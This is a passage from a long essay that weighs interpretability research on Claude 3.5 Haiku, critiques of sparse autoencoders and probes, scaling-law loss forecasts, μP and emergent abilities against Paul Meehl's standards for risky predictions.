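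The last row of the table gives the riskiest prediction. Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature that was active when Haiku added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Adding 59 to a *Polymer* volume number gives the last two digits of its year, which for volume 36 are 95. If Haiku was adding, then replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 should change the last digit of the year to 8, and it did. A worthless theory would have about a one in ten chance of predicting the right digit. The Chinese synonym was also unlikely to appear by chance, because the features came from an English prompt.

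These interventions show what the features can do when researchers manipulate them, which may differ from what they normally do. To turn opposites into synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features about six times as strongly as an ordinary prompt does. Checks of direct effects in the earlier layers were also bound to agree with the graph, because the method holds activations there at their altered values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the model's output.

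"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper describes its published cases as successes and a biased sample, and says that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does. Features for planned words turned up in only about half of the poems examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the tool missed the features. The graphs also can't show what changes where the model attends, which seems to be how one crucial step works in the French version of the question about opposites.

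A forecast about the whole system would also have to cover the other three quarters of the prompts. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues would count finding nothing wrong with a model as only modest evidence that it was safe, because their present methods could easily have missed a problem.

Where circuit tracing works, it lets researchers compare a model's account of its reasoning with the computation that produced the answer. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, the other works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. A psychologist who asked a person the same question would have little except the person's report to go on.

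### Labels for random networks

The evidence from interventions depends on labelling the features correctly, and a convincing label can be easy to produce. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random network can't write a sentence, so it should contain no learned concepts.

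Heap and colleagues scored the features with a common automatic test. A language model reads passages in which a feature was active and writes a description of it. It then sees passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge which marks are in the right places. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model random numbers in place of each token's embedding, and its score fell close to chance. In the model with 70 million weights, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, so the test became less informative as the models grew.

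One possible explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Ordinary language consists of many words that each appear rarely, and random layers may largely preserve that pattern. A feature active on only one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as features for abstract concepts should. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained models, but the score did not reflect it.

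In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on data whose true features they knew, much as Golden and Meehl had tested their statistical method on people's sex, which was already known. The team created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and mixed about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. They then trained four designs of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

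When some features were common and others rare, as in real language, all four designs reproduced the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design, which allows exactly 20 active features at every token, recovered 99.9%. One of the others explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. These artificial data followed the superposition hypothesis exactly, so the designs missed features even though the assumption behind the tool was true.

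The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. They fixed the directions at random values, let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point, or fixed at random values the weights that determine when a feature is active. They trained the rest of each autoencoder as usual on activations from Gemma 2 2B and from a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

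| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Handicapped autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Matching features to descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Only part of each handicapped autoencoder was random, and they had still learned a good deal, so the comparison doesn't prove that ordinary autoencoders find nothing real. Korznikov and colleagues claim only that the four tests can't show that ordinary autoencoders find something real. The last row matters most for the work on Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues rely most on evidence from changing a model. But Korznikov and colleagues tested different tools on smaller models, and a general score for editing is a weaker test than a prediction that 1995 will become 1998.

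### A dead salmon in a scanner

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several of the main methods in interpretability research give plausible explanations even for random networks. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had tested so many points in the brain, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to look significant by chance.

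The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random versions of a network and count how often they do as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + random networks that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + random networks tested)

With 100 random networks, the trained network passes at the usual 5% level only if no more than four of them match it.

The article tries this on linear probes, which predict a property of the text from a weighted sum of the activations. Some probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing on every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks on any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random networks only in the middle layers.

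A third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million weights. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved only slightly on the embeddings, though the last few did clearly better than the random ones. The model had learned some geography, but most of what the probe detected was already in the embeddings.

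Beating chance is a weak test here for much the same reason as in soft psychology. A network with random weights still passes on some information about which words are in a review, and words such as "awful" tend to appear in bad reviews. Meehl would have called this crud. Researchers can measure how much of a result is crud by scrambling the network's weights and repeating the analysis, but psychologists can't run the equivalent control on people.

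This kind of control has limits. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment that the film-review probe couldn't detect with 1,000 sentences. The control also doesn't apply directly to the rhyme experiment, because a random network doesn't write couplets. A better control there is to make the same change at other tokens in the line, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

### Many circuits, one behaviour

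More than one explanation may fit a trained network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit inside it.

Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 readings that treated its units as logical operations, such as AND or OR, and agreed with their activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

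They also took the opposite approach, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that could be carrying them out. To test each match, they overwrote an activation with its value from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. By the first approach, the median was 38 with two units in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, at least up to four. That is mildly encouraging for large models, which learn many tasks, but they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that all of these networks are far from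 language models, and say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example of how this happens. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the network's normal behaviour, so a researcher who removes B and sees no change in the output might conclude that A is the mechanism. But forcing B to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, so B affects the output too.

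| | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations agree in the first column, which covers the network's normal behaviour, but only the last is right in every column. The clock and pizza algorithms were also indistinguishable until researchers damaged the networks and looked at which sums failed. A well-chosen intervention can therefore eliminate some rival explanations, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will do so.

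Large models seem to have many such parallel routes. Lindsey and colleagues found several in almost every prompt they examined, including the one about Dallas. This makes forecasting harder, because two explanations whose predictions have been the same on every prompt so far may lead to different predictions on a new one, or after further training has weakened one of the routes.

### The cyclotron

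All these problems concern the instrument. Meehl's formula for testing a theory lists assumptions about instruments separately from the theory itself, and some instruments are much better supported than others. Meehl used the example of a cyclotron, which speeds up charged particles with electric fields and bends their paths with a magnet. Researchers use it to study the same physics that explains how it works. Psychologists rarely have this advantage. No theory of introversion explains why the stories people tell about ambiguous pictures should reveal how much they want company, so that is a separate auxiliary assumption.

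The tools used on the adding network are closer to the cyclotron, in that established theory supports their use. The mathematics of remainders explains why waves were the right instrument, and researchers used it to work out that they should reorder the numbers before looking for waves in multiplication. Sparse autoencoders have no such backing yet. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, a plausible conjecture about how networks store information. Simon and colleagues hope that their learning mechanics will eventually give interpretability a solid foundation, but for now researchers must find out by trial whether a tool works.

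The effects of interventions are better established than the labels on features. When Lindsey and colleagues overwrote some of Haiku's activations, the model itself computed the new answer, so no theory of the instrument was needed to know that "Austin" had become "Sacramento". It is more doubtful that the overwritten activations stood for Texas. By Meehl's argument from coincidence, if the labels were wrong, it would be odd for the capital, the Chinese synonym and the last digit of the year all to come out as the labels implied. That is good evidence for those particular labels, but there are 30 million features, and researchers check labels in bulk with automatic scores that random networks can also achieve.

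### Full explanation or useful tools

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the whole programme of mechanistic interpretability is misguided. They said a large network is so complex that any faithful explanation of it may be too long for a person to grasp. They prefer to start with the behaviour of the whole system and work down. Hendrycks had already worked with Andy Zou and others on a method of this kind, which looks for directions in a model's activations that correlate with a broad concept such as honesty, without explaining how the network computes them.

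Lindsey and colleagues' results give this argument some support. They call the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers their most consistent finding, and say that a faithful description would apparently need an overwhelmingly large graph. But predicting what a network will do after a particular change doesn't require a complete description of it. The prediction about *Polymer* used one group of features from a total of 30 million features. The argument is stronger against the hope of certifying a whole model, because a single unexplained route could matter there.

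Other critics ask whether the tools are useful. In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and found that linear probes did better. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later said it would judge its research mainly by results on practical tasks. Wu and colleagues also found in 2025 that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and steering a model's output. Korznikov and colleagues cite both studies as part of a growing body of negative results.

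This resembles the contest between the clinician and the formula. A linear probe is a statistical prediction, because it combines the evidence by fixed weights fitted to past cases. It needs no theory of how the model works, and it beats a method meant to find the model's real concepts. Meehl exempted practical generalisations of this kind from his criticism of weak theories, since it only matters whether they work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that a practical test without a random control or an estimate of uncertainty can also mislead, as the film-review probes show.

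Researchers who still pursue full explanation can reply that a probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise its couplet, so they would have had no reason to build a probe for a planned rhyme. They compare their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it, and they regard their present method as a stepping stone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't rule out the goal of finding the one algorithm that a network really uses, but it points out that this first requires evidence that singles out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found such evidence lacking.

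The microscope comparison justifies more research, but it doesn't yet justify forecasts. For recurring cases, such as harmful requests that resemble earlier ones, the evidence so far favours the probe. Only an account of the mechanism could predict a new kind of misbehaviour, as with the first atomic bomb, because there are no past cases to fit a probe to. Lindsey and colleagues have shown that such an account can predict a surprising answer to a prompt they have already traced, but not yet that it can do so for a prompt nobody has examined.

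## Numerical predictions of training loss and settings

Developers have to decide whether to pay for a large training run before they have a network to inspect. They therefore forecast the loss the model will reach, which is simpler than its behaviour. These forecasts are the closest AI research comes to the point predictions Meehl asked for.

### A formula for the loss

A language model's loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Researchers average this loss over many tokens, usually from text they kept out of training. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 128,256 has a loss of 11.76.

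In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The exponent for computing power was about −0.05, so each tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 11%.

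Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. No model can get a loss below 1.69, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited training data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

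The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is 0.0835 and the data term 0.1632, so the formula gives a loss of about 1.937. Ten times the computing power would allow about 3.16 times as many weights and 3.16 times as much text. The size term would shrink to 0.0564 and the data term to 0.1182, for a loss of about 1.865. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%. That is a small gain for ten times the computing power, but the prediction is definite enough that a run ending at a loss of 1.80 or 1.93 would show that the formula was wrong.

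### Forecasts made before the result

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. OpenAI fitted a power law to the losses of smaller models, trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell on the fitted curve. OpenAI published this as a graph, without giving the predicted and observed losses as numbers. The forecast appeared together with the result, so outsiders have to take the company's word that the forecast came first.

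Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has since made forecasts that others can check. Its *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast of the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion weights and trained on about 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less computing power than the training run, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

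A percentage is enough to work out a score on Meehl's corroboration index, which multiplies how close a prediction came by how little it allowed. The forecast was a single number, so its tolerance is zero and its intolerance is 1. For a model of this size and this much text, the 2022 formula gives a loss of about 2.01, which will serve as a rough stand-in, and 0.2% of that is 0.004. The Spielraum, the range of values that were plausible beforehand, is a matter of judgement:

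| Range treated as plausible beforehand | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from perfection to blind guessing | 11.76 | .9997 |
| From the loss of a model with 300 times less computing power (2.46) down to the floor (1.69) | 0.77 | .995 |
| Within 0.05 of a curve drawn by eye through the small runs | 0.10 | .96 |

The first range is far too wide, since nobody expected a big model to do no better than guessing, but the forecast scores well even on the last range. A prediction that the big model would only beat the small ones would score 0 on the second range, because it rules out nothing there. None of the soft psychology predictions described so far scores near .96 on such a narrow range.

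*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) describes a second forecast. Marin had registered a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token (here, 16 billion of 129 billion). The run's loss was lower than forecast. A lower loss is better for people who want to use the model, but it is still an error in the law's prediction, and Meehl's index would fall as much as it would for a loss that was too high by the same amount. With the middle range in the table, an error of 0.02 would lower the index by about .03.

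Researchers can also forecast loss from less than a full series of trained models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that they can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training. The paper also reports that a law fitted to one family of language models, plus a single model from another family, sometimes predicts the second family's loss accurately. This doesn't always work because the way loss depends on size differs between families.

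Companies have little reason to publicise failed forecasts, so the published successes probably make the method look more reliable than it is. A registered forecast avoids this problem because anyone can see if it fails.

### How the 2020 rule was replaced

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power must choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computing power to enlarge the model. For a tenfold increase, they recommended a model about 5.4 times bigger and 1.9 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2.

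They tested this against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used a similar amount of computing power but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on nearly every test. The prediction was fairly risky, because developers at the time were competing to build ever larger models.

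The 2020 theory's claim that loss follows a smooth curve survived. Its advice about how to divide the budget depended on what Meehl would call auxiliary assumptions, including that every model in the comparison had been trained about as well as it could be. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the faulty advice on the learning rate, the size of each training step, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths, so in some runs the learning rate had not finished falling when the loss was measured.

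That diagnosis was partly wrong. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 rule and looked for its cause. They found that the earlier work had left out the computation in the network's last layer, had used a warm-up period at the start of training that was too long for small models, and had not adjusted the training method to each model's size. When they corrected these problems they got the 2022 rule, and this result did not depend on carefully lowering the learning rate.

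The auxiliaries were therefore mostly to blame, and researchers found this out by testing them one at a time, which supporters of ego depletion have rarely managed to do. But there was also very little theory to protect. Nothing known about how networks learn implied that a model should grow 5.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute budget. If a theory had predicted the correct rate, the 2020 result would have looked suspicious immediately, as a reading that conflicts with theory does to a physicist. Without one, researchers could find the mistake only by taking more measurements.

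The 2022 formula has needed correcting too. Its exponent for data, 0.28, matters because it sets how much each extra page of text is worth. *If the experiment in the Chinchilla paper is repeated*, a question on a prediction market, asked whether a credible replication before 2026 would put the exponent above 0.32. At 0.28, ten times the data shrinks the data term to 52% of its old value, and at 0.32 to 48%. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, reconstructed the original data from DeepMind's graphs and fitted the same formula again. They got an exponent of 0.37 and a higher floor of 1.82. The two versions agree fairly well on Chinchilla itself and drift apart after that:

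| Computing power | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times more | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 times more | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The 1.78 in the last row is below the refit's floor, so the two fits contradict each other about a model that large, even though both describe much the same data.

Another of DeepMind's methods can give the wrong model size. Researchers train several models of different sizes on the same budget, plot the loss against the logarithm of size, and take the lowest point of a parabola fitted to the results. A parabola is symmetrical, but the true curve isn't if size and data have different exponents, so the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place even when the data contain no noise. Xu, Elmatad and colleagues showed this with artificial data in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. For a run as big as the largest Llama 3 model, they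 estimate that developers using the method would build a model with too few weights and waste about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. That is a modest sum for such a run, and the method is still good enough for most purposes.

### Settings that carry over to larger models

Developers must also choose the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate and the size of the random starting weights. They can try many values on a small model, but not on one that costs millions to train, and the best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. A rule derived from theory, called maximal update parametrization (μP), solves much of this problem.

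A unit in a neural network adds up signals from *n* units in the layer before it. The starting weights are random, some positive and some negative, so the signals largely cancel and their total grows only as the square root of *n*. A layer with 10,000 units instead of 100 produces a total 10 times bigger. To keep the total steady, the starting weights must be proportional to 1/√*n*. Engineers have known this since the 1990s, and it follows from the central limit theorem, a basic result in statistics about sums of random quantities.

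The changes made by training don't cancel in this way, because gradient descent moves every weight in whichever direction lowers the loss. The changes push the total the same way, so their combined effect grows in proportion to *n* and is 100 times bigger in the wider layer. Each change must therefore shrink as 1/*n*, faster than the starting weights do. If a developer scales both the same way, a very wide network either becomes unstable or falls into what theorists call the lazy regime, where each weight moves so little that the network's internal representations barely change, although its output does.

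Simon and colleagues describe how several groups solved this problem, essentially by scaling the network's last layer by 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*, so that the earlier layers have to change more to compensate. Greg Yang and Edward Hu then worked out the right scaling for every layer, which became μP. Under μP, training approaches a fixed pattern as the network gets wider, so the best learning rate should stay almost the same, and a developer can find it on a narrow network and use it on a wide one.

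In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V*. They tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them unchanged on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for GPT-3 at that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training it once. They also plotted the loss against the learning rate for networks of several widths. The best learning rate changed with width under ordinary scaling but stayed about the same under μP, as the theory implies.

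The comparison with GPT-3 was only directional. The prediction about the learning rate was much riskier, and the theory supplied its numbers. The powers of 1/2 and 1 follow from how sums behave and can be derived without training a network. Kataria's formula for the timing of grokking also contains a power of the width, −0.27, but that number came only from a fit.

Meehl thought that very few derivations from theory to prediction are tight, even in physics, and the derivation of μP has gaps too. It holds strictly only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers width better than anything else. For depth there are at least two possible scalings, 1/depth and 1/√depth, which lead to different kinds of network, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which matters more. The length of training needs a further adjustment. Marin multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion ÷ tokens)^0.3,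 which cuts it to about a fifth for its largest model. μP also predicts that the best learning rate will carry over from a small model to a larger one, but not what that rate is, so somebody still has to search for it on the small model.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginnings of a proper science. Their April 2026 paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, gives five lines of evidence for this view.

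Removing the nonlinear step from every unit simplifies a network enough that, in certain cases, theorists can calculate the whole course of training exactly. Such a network still learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. Another simplification treats the network's output as changing in proportion to changes in its weights. It accurately predicts test performance for networks in the lazy regime, but often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need because it leaves out the learning of new internal representations.

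A second kind of evidence comes from limits such as infinite width. The ideal gas law is exact only for infinitely many particles but still describes a real tank of gas very well, and the hope is that these limits will describe real networks in the same way. The third kind is simple empirical laws, including the scaling laws, which have been compared to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. The fourth is progress in separating the effects of settings from everything else, with μP as a leading example. The last is that different networks, trained on different tasks, often behave alike.

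They also list seven aims for the theory. Scaling laws and μP meet some of them:

| Aim | What it asks for | Scaling laws | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Derivation from a basic description of training | No | Yes, for very wide networks |
| Mathematical | Exact statements about quantities | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive | Claims that simple experiments can check | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehensive | One picture of training, representations and final weights | No, only the loss | In part |
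| Intuitive | Simple and illuminating | In part | Yes |
| Useful | Help for engineers, including those working on safety | Yes | Yes |
| Humble | Clear limits to where it applies | Seldom | In part |

Meehl would have recognised the demands for exact numbers, checkable predictions and a statement of where the theory stops working. When a theory's limits are stated, its defenders can't excuse its failures by blaming whichever auxiliary assumption is most convenient. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down for small or specially built networks.

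The name "learning mechanics" comes from the idea that training moves a network's weights much as forces move objects. In the comparison with biology and physics, the circuits traced in Haiku belong to the biology of networks, while the loss formula and μP belong to the physics because they deal with how training goes for networks in general and don't explain any particular answer.

The case rests largely on what the theory might do in the future, as they partly admit when they write that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They list predicting scaling laws as an open problem, so their theory doesn't yet explain the best-known regularity in the field. They do claim some practical influence already, through scaling laws that guide how developers allocate computing power and through settings that carry over from small models to larger ones.

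### The charge of alchemy

Complaints about the gap between practice and theory predate chatbots. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his speech, he said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked, since alchemists helped develop metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was a poor basis for systems that make decisions about people's health or shape public debate.

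One of his examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the tendency of each layer's inputs to change as earlier layers learn. Researchers repeated this explanation for years, mostly without testing it. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added shifting noise after the rescaling, and the networks still trained about as well as before. Because the technique worked, researchers had kept accepting an explanation that had little to do with its success, a pattern psychologists would recognise.

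Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that engineering usually comes before theory. People built telescopes before they had a full theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. Simon and colleagues make the same point with the steam engine and the aeroplane. The examples are fair, but in each case people eventually found the theory. Doctors trusted many treatments for centuries, such as bloodletting, that no theory ever vindicated.

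Work since 2017 has partly answered Rahimi. μP is the sort of result he was asking for, a rule that follows from a stated argument and saves engineers a great deal of trial and error. But trial and error is still the main method. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a model with a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active for each token, describes the company's development process as a "hill-climbing machine". The process aims to make many improvements quickly, and uses a framework based on scaling to decide which changes to adopt. This is much more systematic than alchemy, but the framework is partly a substitute for explanation, because engineers can adopt a change that helps small models and keeps helping as they grow without knowing why it helps.

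### Is a scaling law only a table?

A sceptic could say that a scaling law is just an actuarial table. Its numbers are fitted to past cases, like the weights in a formula for predicting parole violation, and it doesn't explain why they have the values they do. Meehl exempted such generalisations from his criticism, but he didn't count them as theories. If the sceptic is right, the .96 above is evidence that developers keep good records, but it doesn't show whether they understand neural networks.

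The formula doesn't describe a mechanism, and its predictions are badly wrong outside the conditions it was fitted to. For a model trained on a single token, it predicts a loss of more than 400, whereas a model that had learned nothing would score about 11. It also implies that a bigger model is always better for a fixed amount of text, but a big enough model trained repeatedly on the same text can memorise it and get worse on new text. An insurer's table is similarly unreliable at ages where nobody has been insured.

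But a table of past cases normally covers only cases like those in it. Burgess's count of favourable facts was for Illinois parolees, and he would have had no grounds for applying it to a prisoner with 300 times as much of some trait as anyone in his records. Developers routinely extrapolate this way with scaling laws, and Marin's prediction was right to within 0.2%. A regularity that holds that far beyond the data is evidence about the process behind it, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion were before Newton explained them.

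Newton's theory did two things that Kepler's laws could not. It explained where they came from, and it showed where they would fail, since the planets pull on each other as well as being pulled by the sun. Theorists have started on the first task for scaling laws. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, describes a model that can be solved exactly. It starts from the fact that real data contain a few strong patterns and a long tail of weak ones, with the strength of the *k*th pattern falling as a power of *k*. In the simplest version of the argument, a network with more weights and more data learns more of the patterns in order, and its loss is the total strength of those it has missed:

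remaining loss ≈ K^−α + (K+1)^−α + … ∝ K^−(α−1)

K is the number of patterns learned, and α measures how fast their strength falls. If α is 1.3, learning ten times as many patterns halves the remaining loss. Because the patterns in the data follow a power law, the loss does too. The same model implies that network size and training data should grow in proportion, which agrees with the 2022 rule.

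This is a real explanation, but agreeing with a rule that was already known is not a risky prediction. A risky prediction would require measuring α in a large body of text, calculating the exponent of the loss from it, and then training the models to check the result. Simon and colleagues still consider predicting scaling laws an open problem, so the exponents for large language models are measured rather than predicted.

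Theory has done even less on the second task, predicting where the laws will stop holding. A developer can't tell from the 2022 formula whether it might break down at a hundred times today's computing power, or with a new design or a different kind of data. This makes it closer to a table than to nuclear physics, however accurate it has been. Its predictions depend mostly on the ceteris paribus clause, and a developer usually finds out that the clause has failed when the loss differs from the prediction.

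Scaling laws are still in everyday use in 2026, but for a narrower job than early enthusiasm suggested. Developers no longer closely follow the 2022 Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens for each weight, because it minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on far more text than the rule recommends is cheaper to run. Marin's largest model was trained on about 25 tokens for each weight, whereas Meta had trained the smallest Llama 3 model on roughly 1,900. Marin warns that its recipe is not meant for models that will be used heavily. Some researchers have also stopped relying on a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes an almost purely actuarial approach, training a neural network to forecast how accurate other networks will become without assuming any particular curve.

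Developers now do much of their training after the loss has finished falling, by rewarding a model for solving problems. Microsoft AI reports that performance also improves steadily and roughly logarithmically over a long period of this training. That would be another empirical law with fitted numbers, and the formulas for the loss don't imply it.

Critics mostly accept that the loss is predictable but question how useful the predictions are. According to Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the test loss from the first stage of training, and that the results for actual tasks are murky. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Dubach also cites, doubts that models which keep getting better at predicting text are doing much more than memorising it. Neither objection is to the loss forecasts themselves.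 If a law that came close on earlier runs predicts that a model will reach a loss of 1.865, the developer has a real point prediction but still has to find out what a model with that loss can do.

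## From training loss to abilities

A loss is an average over every token in a test text, while an ability such as arithmetic affects only a few of those tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. The previous model gave the right answers a probability of under 1%, a loss of about 5 on each, and a new model gets every sum right. This improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00005. Marin's preregistered forecast was off by up to about 0.004, eighty times as much, so we could not tell even from a forecast that good whether a model will learn to add.

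Philosophers of science call a statement that connects the terms of two theories a "bridge law". The usual example relates the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so that a physicist can calculate one from the other. A bridge law for AI would turn a forecast of a model's loss into a forecast of its score on a particular task. Much of the argument over whether anyone can find such a law has concerned "emergent abilities".

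### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Its examples come from published tests of five model families, each with models of several sizes. In the main examples, the prompt contained a few solved problems followed by a new one.

| Task | First model clearly above chance | Weights |
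|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of understanding words | PaLM | 540 billion |

Wei and colleagues counted a task as showing an emergent ability if models did no better than random guessing up to some size and much better beyond it, but they set no numerical cut-off. Two of them sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors, by looking at the results. They list 67 tasks with a jump, 58 with smooth improvement and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because scores were unrelated to model size. Their full list, which includes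 examples from elsewhere, has 137 abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

Arithmetic was one of the first examples of an ability that improves abruptly with model size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a significant jump between the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion weights. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives scores on one benchmark of 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Some of this abruptness comes from the choice of sizes, since the largest model is about 13 times the size of the next largest, with none in between.

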